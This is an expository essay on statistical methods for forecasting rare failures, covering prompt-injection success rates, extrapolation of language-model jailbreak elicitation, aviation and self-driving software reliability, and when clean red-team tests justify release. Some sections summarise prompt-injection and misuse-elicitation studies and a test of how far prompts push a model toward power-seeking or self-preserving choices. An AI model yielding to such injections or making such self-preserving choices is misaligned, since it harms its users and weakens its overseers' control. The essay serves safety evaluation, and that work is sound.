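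Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If all cases had been equally easy, 20 attempts would have brought the rate to 98%. Because the results differed so much between the two settings, a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

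Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In a public competition whose results Gray Swan released in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026).

Such comparisons are harder when developers publish only one number. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 attempts in two other settings. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A single score can't distinguish a model that fails everywhere once in a hundred attempts from one with a few consistent weaknesses, so it doesn't show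 whether the model needs protection against repeated attempts or repairs to specific weaknesses.

Willison (2026) took one assistant's resistance to 6,000 attempts as a sign that training against prompt injection works. He still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attempts is below 0.05%, but this bound doesn't apply to methods that none of the 6,000 attempts used.

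## Forecasting rare language model failures from small tests

A test that records only whether each answer was acceptable discards information about how likely the model was to fail. A model may refuse two requests in a test even though it would fulfil one of them once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. The first refusal is a near miss, and near misses can help predict failures that are probably too rare to appear in a small test.

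In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use queries that came close to causing failures to forecast rare ones. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method measures this probability for every query in a small test, then extrapolates from the highest values to a deployment with many more queries. A larger deployment adds new queries rather than just repeated attempts at one request, and one of them may be unusually likely to produce the behaviour.

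### Ten scores and a straight line

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. Scores can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Score all m test queries and keep the ten highest scores.
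2. Estimate how rare each score is. About one query in m scores as high as the top one, two in m as high as the second, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
4. Find the score at which the line gives a share of 1 in n. This is the forecast for the worst of n deployment queries.

As an invented example, suppose the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries are −1.60, −1.72, −1.79, −1.84, −1.88, −1.91, −1.94, −1.96, −1.98 and −2.00. They lie almost exactly on a line, and the worst score rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

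| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.8 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.4 | 22% |

With one answer per query, such a test would find no failures more than 95% of the time. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with up to about 300 failures in 100,000 queries. If all scores follow the line, the expected number of failures in those 100,000 queries is four or five.

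The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of curves. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to this family, or how many queries it takes to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family only by analogy with the training of language models, where the prediction error shrinks as a power of the computation used. The case for the line therefore depends mainly on how accurate its predictions are.

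### Forecasts against simulated deployments

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. From these they drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. In most experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one exact sentence containing the forbidden information. They could calculate the chance of that sentence from the model's word probabilities in a single run, without sampling thousands of answers per query.

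The forecast for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. For misuse, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 deployment queries.

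The forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the log-normal fit. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Even these misses were small in absolute terms, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The line predicted how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. It was also more accurate in a test without hostile users, where the researchers forecast how strongly the worst of many job instructions would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards a power-seeking or self-preserving choice in a multiple-choice question. The average error in that test was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

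A model can reveal the same information in many ways, not only in one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword that signaled the information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

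The method underestimates 34% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would do so half the time. Part of this caution comes from how the method fits its line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated that it overestimates even when the tail is perfectly straight. With 100 times as many deployment queries as test queries, the average forecast matches the worst query expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger. This margin does not reflect the model's safety, and a tail that bends toward higher risk than the line predicts can easily erase it.

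### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating how likely a small language model is to choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) given a random input from a stated distribution. They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true values by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

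One approach is *importance sampling*. Suppose an output occurs exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester can sample from a different distribution, in which half of the inputs contain the word, and will see the output in about half of the runs. The tester then weights each occurrence of the output by the ratio of the word's frequencies in the two distributions, which is 2 in a million. Averaging over all runs gives the correct estimate of about 1 in a million. This method requires the tester to find inputs that trigger the output.

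Extrapolating from the model's internal activations avoids that search. The activations used are the several hundred numbers the model computes just before it chooses a token. Wu and Hilton recorded these lists of numbers for random inputs, split each list into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,536 lists this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the rare token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In the experiments, both this method and importance sampling beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

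Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, even though the probability of a given output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. In the hashed version of the 60-bit program, if the hash also has 60 bits, each string has a 1 in 2^60 chance of being bad, so the expected number of bad strings is one. There is about a 37% chance that no string is bad, and the estimate is the same whether there are no bad strings or three. A violation probability can therefore be estimated well without determining whether any violation exists.

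*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, on Wu and Hilton's test problems, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method overestimated their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of nine successive levels, the estimated probability is 10^-9. This method reduced the bias but made the errors vary more from token to token, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. They describe it as "not a formal safety-certification method".

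Other researchers have applied such methods to larger models:

- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates sampling on the kinds of arithmetic word problem that models tend to get wrong. Models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy still differed by up to 2.4 times in their failure rates.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often prompts make GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the models' internals. However, they built the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often this happens in deployment.
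- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed query, which is what the forecasting method needs. They shifted a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that, and reweighted them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough for a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

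Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen queries, with good results. This was a much easier test than a hundredfold extrapolation, because there were only slightly more than twice as many unseen queries as test queries, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets.

### Where the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same pool, but real users change what they ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which developers take conversations from earlier deployments, have the new model write the next reply, and check the results. They can then publish expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users encounter. Eshra and colleagues note that this approach loses precision when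 failures are very rare. Small differences between test and deployment can also matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their worst query if the deployment is large enough.

The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt to the model's replies. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the open model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker who keeps whichever rewordings work isn't drawing queries at random, so the forecasts no longer apply.

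Even when queries are drawn at random from a single source, the tail may change shape further out. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts labeled "toxic" that people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts erred on the high side, possibly because one model generated all their queries from a single set of instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than real prompts.

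The forecast can miss a rare kind of query that has its own cause of failure. In the invented example, suppose that one query in 5,000 uses an unusual text encoding, and that the model gives a harmful answer to such queries 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them. In that case the ten highest scores don't change, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries stays at 11%. But those 100,000 queries will include about 20 with the encoding, so the true worst case is 90%, and the expected number of failures is about 22 instead of four or five. Fitting the same scores another way wouldn't help, because none of them comes from a query with the encoding. If the test did include one, its score of 2.25 would be far above the rest, and the tester would notice it.

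The rule of three holds in this example, since 22 failures is well below its limit of 300. The forecast is much lower than that limit because it assumes that the tail stays straight, whereas the rule works for a tail of any shape.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models to make the line's predictions accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password. The rare, highly effective prompts in that game were usually missing from the small test sets, as in the encoding example. But the training data had to include such prompts, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement for a kind of failure that nobody has thought to sample.

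When the assumptions hold, a forecast can distinguish between two models that both showed no failures in testing, and can estimate how large a deployment can get before its worst query reaches a chosen elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that developers can update the forecast and intervene before a failure occurs. But the method can't show that no query will ever reach the chosen level. Its forecast line never levels off, so with enough queries it predicts an elicitation probability close to 100% for any model, even one whose true probabilities never exceed 1%.

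## Flight software and self-driving cars: reliability beyond what testing can show

A language model's answers come with probabilities, so near misses can help forecast its failures. Conventional control software seldom has near misses. Given the same inputs and internal state, it produces the same output, right or wrong, and one unusual combination of events can make it fail even though it handles all similar cases correctly. Testers can therefore only count failures, and very few are permitted in aviation.

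The usual target for a critical aircraft system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and every aircraft carries many such systems. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

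### Why longer testing and debugging fall short

Developers fix faults as they find them, and a *reliability growth model* extrapolates the improvement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, asked whether such a model could shorten the testing. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would reach that rate. But the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear, so using the model would save almost no testing time.

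Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error once in 5,000 years of running.

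As with rare jailbreaks, the more reliable the software is, the more testing it takes to confirm its reliability. The effort needed for a proof depends instead on the program's size and structure.

Testing works better for software that seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets the aviation target takes about 1.3 years of testing. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than an autopilot is. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

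The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that its unknown failure rate is λ. It survives a further time t with probability e^(−λt). If all values of λ seemed equally likely beforehand, the clean record gives each one a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over them gives

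chance of surviving a further time t = t₀/(t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, but a different neutral prior doesn't help much. The Jeffreys prior raises the two figures to 71% and 3%. In one of their examples, an observer who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the software has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours must have put that chance at 46% before the test.

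### Versions that fail together

Aircraft carry spare computers because hardware rarely fails in two places at once. But copies of one program share all its faults, so engineers tried having separate teams write different versions and using whichever output most versions produced.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million, and the software runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 3 × 10^-12 per run, or about 10^-8 per hour. If they always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the probability is 0.36% per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

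John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, even if the programmers worked separately.

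Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but nobody can claim the figure obtained by multiplying their failure probabilities without measuring joint failures directly. Butler and Finelli give a case where versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

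### Starting from a belief that there are no faults

Certifiers do approve flight software, after tests that fall far short of 3 billion hours. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how this could be reasonable. Reviews of requirements, design and code say little about how often software fails. They support the belief that it has no serious faults at all, and fault-free software never fails, however long it runs. Let π be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails on a given flight if it is faulty. The chance of n flights without a failure is

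π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so if π is 99%, the chance stays above 99% no matter how many flights the fleet makes.

Nobody knows q, so assessors using *conservative Bayesian inference* state only beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general formula for the worst case.

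For example, suppose π = 90%, the software has completed 1,000 test flights without a failure, and we want to know the risk of failure in the next 1,000. The worst value of q is about 0.07%, at which faulty software passes the test 48.7% of the time. A fault with a much larger q would have shown up in the test, and one with a much smaller q would hardly matter.

1. Before the test, the software is fault-free with probability 90% and faulty with probability 10%.
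2. It passes with probability 90% + 10% × 48.7% = 94.9%. Given a pass, the probability that it is fault-free rises to 90/94.9, which is also about 94.9%, and 5.1% remains for faulty software.
3. It survives the next 1,000 flights with probability 94.9% + 5.1% × 48.7%, or about 97.4%.

The same calculation for other beliefs and longer periods, always after 1,000 clean flights, gives these chances of no failure:

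| Prior belief that there are no faults | Next 1,000 flights | Next 10,000 | Next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all failure rates equally likely) | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Even a 50% prior belief changes the outlook greatly. But in the last column the answer is nearly identical to the prior belief, so the test added almost nothing.

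Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers avoid that column by "bootstrapping". Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while all aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more. At first, however, certifiers need confidence only in the first six months of service by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, certifiers can use them as test evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on test evidence from flights carrying passengers.

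The argument then depends on where π comes from. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). It therefore takes eight successes to justify 90% and 98 to justify 99%. Counting these successes requires knowing that the earlier products were free of faults, which is the original problem again. The argument also assumes that test runs are independent of each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that any doubt about this eventually undermines the confidence gained from a failure-free record.

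### Self-driving cars and the 275 million miles

Matching human drivers is a much lower standard than meeting the aviation rules. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using that rate, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The estimate again follows the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile.

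Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, redid the estimate with conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts with some belief that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean record has to improve them only about twofold, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a 171-fold improvement, which takes 476 million miles.

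The method can also require far more test miles than the usual methods after a failure. After one death, showing that the death rate is below about 4 per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with a 90% prior belief, compared with about one billion under standard neutral priors.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the 2016 estimate. That does not settle the question of deaths, because the estimate applies only if no deaths occur, the software stays the same throughout, and the roads resemble those behind the national average. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

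The evidence is strong for more common crashes. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, or about 185 where human drivers would have had 1,026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55 according to Waymo's data page, which implies about three crashes where 58 would have been expected. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

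A fleet can show that it has fewer common crashes long before it can show that it has fewer rare ones. By its June update, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta and already had significantly fewer of the common types of crashes than human drivers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Human drivers would have averaged 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. A fleet that never crashed could show that its rate is below 4.06 crashes per million miles after about 740,000 miles. Showing the same for deaths would take about 370 times as many miles.

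Fewer serious crashes do make fewer deaths likely. The inference would fail if some rare fault caused deaths without first causing many lesser crashes.

### Rules, back-ups and safe stops

Aviation regulators responded to the testing problem by excluding software faults from the 10^-9 requirement. The industry's guidance document, DO-178, explained in 1985 that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. It specifies good practice instead. The current version, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at the fourth most critical level.

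Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then certified the software by a method that could not show it. Some readers defended the rules with the same argument, reasoning that nobody can demand the impossible. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, admitted limits to what the authority could establish about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success.

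Another response is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free simulated demands can support that figure, and a separate safety system has to provide any further reliability required. Some designs have exceeded these modest limits. Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that fails on at most one demand in ten million, and a later proposed reactor needed one that fails on at most one in a billion.

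The separate system helps most if it is very simple. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that avoids the trouble with voting. One channel does the full job and sometimes fails. The other does only what is essential, and is simple enough that it may be perfect. The system fails only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect, so

chance of system failure ≤ (chance that the first fails) × (chance that the second is imperfect).

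If the first probability is 1 in 10,000 and the second is 1 in 100, the bound is one in a million. The two can be multiplied because perfection does not vary from one input to the next, so hard inputs cannot make the two events dependent. An assessor's doubts about the two numbers may still be connected, for example if both numbers rely on the same specification.

Such a back-up also needs a safe state to switch to. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, which is one reason its software has such an extreme reliability target.

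### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof can justify believing that software is free of faults when testing can't. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, which is more than most projects could take on.

AI has sharply lowered the cost of formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had explained that language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so a model's mistakes waste time but do no harm.

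The seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification, while the proofs for the 123 libraries cover particular security properties. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This worst-case guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone could test, but it does not cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or wrong answers that cause no memory error.

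A proof also applies only to a formal description, which may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993. At the time, they knew of no practical problem small and well understood enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance. Proof tools have improved enormously since, but even a perfect proof can't show that the specification is right. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, a record that would show how far to trust a proof.

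### Learned driving

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* states that driving software learned from data cannot be expected to be free of faults, so the argument for fault-freeness fails at its first step. With π = 0, only the shrinking term of the survival formula remains. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from a belief that the car meets some target failure rate, but then even a very long failure-free record cannot support a claim that the failure rate is lower than that target.

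They suggest the belief could rest on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a learned channel proposes a path, a monitor approves or rejects it, and a fallback channel brings the car to a safe state. Engineers can use conventional methods to verify a monitor that compares speeds and distances.

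But the monitor depends on a perception unit to detect pedestrians. *Safe AI* (2022) considers a case where all the other parts may be perfect. If they are, the chance of an accident is the chance that the perception unit is faulty multiplied by the chance that its faults lead to an accident. All the remaining uncertainty is then in the learned part, where proof is weakest.

Monitors are also hard to evaluate from experience. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to simulate what the car would have done otherwise to find out whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad show that if operators log a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs cautiously.

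A clean driving record is direct evidence only about the software version that was driving, so retraining raises the question of how much more testing is needed. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles required by the assessor with a 90% prior belief, and the developers then release an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and another 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed, if the assessor is 80% confident. For a small edit to ordinary code, an engineer may be able to justify 99% confidence by showing what the edit affects. Retraining can change millions of parameters, which makes it much harder to say which situations the car will handle differently.

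## Clean safety tests of language models and the decision to stop testing

Each new language model has no record of public use, so its developer has to decide from tests whether to release it. When to stop testing depends on how much clean test results should change the developer's mind about the model's safety.

### How far a clean record moves belief

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a new model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests or to half as many, 0.05%. The model then gets through 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, without a harmful answer. The *likelihood ratio* of this clean record is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate:

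[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77.

The developer updates by multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. Even odds become 0.77 to 1, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the ratio to work out which claims a test can support. It is roughly e^(−d), where d is the difference between the numbers of failures that the two rates predict. A clean record is therefore informative only if the higher rate would have produced several failures:

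| Rates compared | Prompts | Failures predicted | Likelihood ratio of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 458 | 4.6 or 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 520 | 0.52 or 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 520 | 0.005 or 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 0.0014% or 0.0007% | 100,000 | 1.4 or 0.7 | 0.50 |

The first row shows a tenfold update from a small test. The last row shows a limit on what testing can establish. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, that many prompts without a failure can't halve the odds of the higher rate. Comparing the higher rate with zero instead of with half its value would lower the limit only to 0.7 in 100,000. Running a million prompts would make the limit ten times lower, but any finite number of prompts leaves some limit.

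Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur's example compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts. It is correct but misleading, because both results favour the lower rate. A 1% rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one raises the odds of the lower rate about sevenfold, and seeing none raises them about 14-fold.

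These figures assume independent prompts, but real test sets contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard approximation in which n prompts, in families of m with correlation ρ, count as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153, and the 14-fold update shrinks to about twofold. The judge can also introduce dependencies. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that dependencies from learned evaluators can invalidate a statistical certificate, so that a system appears certified while violating its safety constraints.

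The prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur found that prompts in two public test sets were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This difference is not necessarily a flaw in a test of resistance to attack, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

### Why a good tester is worth thousands of prompts

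The same formula applies to *red-teaming*, in which testers actively try to provoke failures. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign cuts the odds to a ninth. To change the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor, a tester with a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts. Reading the source code of the 60-bit program is an extreme case of a good test.

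A tester who finds harm in safe and unsafe models alike is less useful. If q₁ is 90% but q₀ is 85%, five clean campaigns together cut the odds less than one clean campaign by the better tester. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a method is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

Measuring q₁ requires a model known to have the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch the flaw. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

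### Stopping once an average is precise enough

Many tests measure an average score, and these can often stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a stopping rule from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of trials, a statistical model computes a range that contains the true score with 97% probability. Testing stops once the range is less than 5 percentage points wide, or once further trials barely narrow it.

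Pilditch tried the rule in nine settings, with three kinds of score and low, medium and high performance. Each full test had about 2,000 trials, with about 200 questions asked ten times each. The rule would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

A range 5 points wide is useless for rare events, since it can include both 0.001% and 1%. The rule is therefore more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%, for instance when a model hardly ever succeeds at a dangerous task, and treats the range as five times wider than it is. By a simple calculation that assumes all rates were equally likely beforehand, testing then stops after about 350 trials without a success instead of about 70. That helps with events that happen once in a hundred trials, but a model that succeeds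 once in 10,000 would still have no successes in 350 trials 97% of the time. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, though Pilditch examined it separately.

### When the next batch is worth its cost

A developer who has to decide on release needs a rule that takes the stakes into account. Let P be the probability that the model has a certain flaw, L the loss from releasing a flawed model, and D the cost of holding back a sound one. Releasing then costs P × L on average and holding back costs (1 − P) × D. Releasing is better when

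P/(1 − P) < D/L.

Kaur derives the same threshold. Another batch of tests has value only if some result would move the developer across that threshold. Its value is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the result. The developer should continue testing as long as a batch of some size is worth more than it costs.

Take a common, mild harm. A flawed model insults the user in 1% of replies, and a sound one never does. Suppose P is 50%, L and D are both $1 million, and each test prompt costs $1. A single insult reveals the flaw, and the developer then holds the model back. Otherwise the value of going on falls quickly:

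| Clean prompts so far | Probability of the flaw | Value of the next 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $317,000 |
| 100 | 27% | $170,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | $4,100 |
| 800 | 0.03% | $204 |
| 900 | 0.01% | $75 |

The next 100 prompts always cost $100, so the developer should stop after about 900 and release the model.

For a rare, severe harm, suppose a flawed model gives real help with a weapon in one request in ten million. Suppose also that the chance of a flaw, P, is 1%, the loss from releasing a flawed model, L, is $10 billion, and the loss from holding back a sound one, D, is $10 million. Releasing the model would cost $100 million on average and holding it back $9.9 million, so the developer holds it back. Release becomes the better choice only if the odds of a flaw fall from 1 to 99 to below 1 to 1,000, which takes 23 million clean prompts and costs $23 million. But no test can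 be worth more than $9.9 million, the expected cost of holding back, so the developer should not run even the first batch of random prompts. It should keep holding the model back or look for better evidence.

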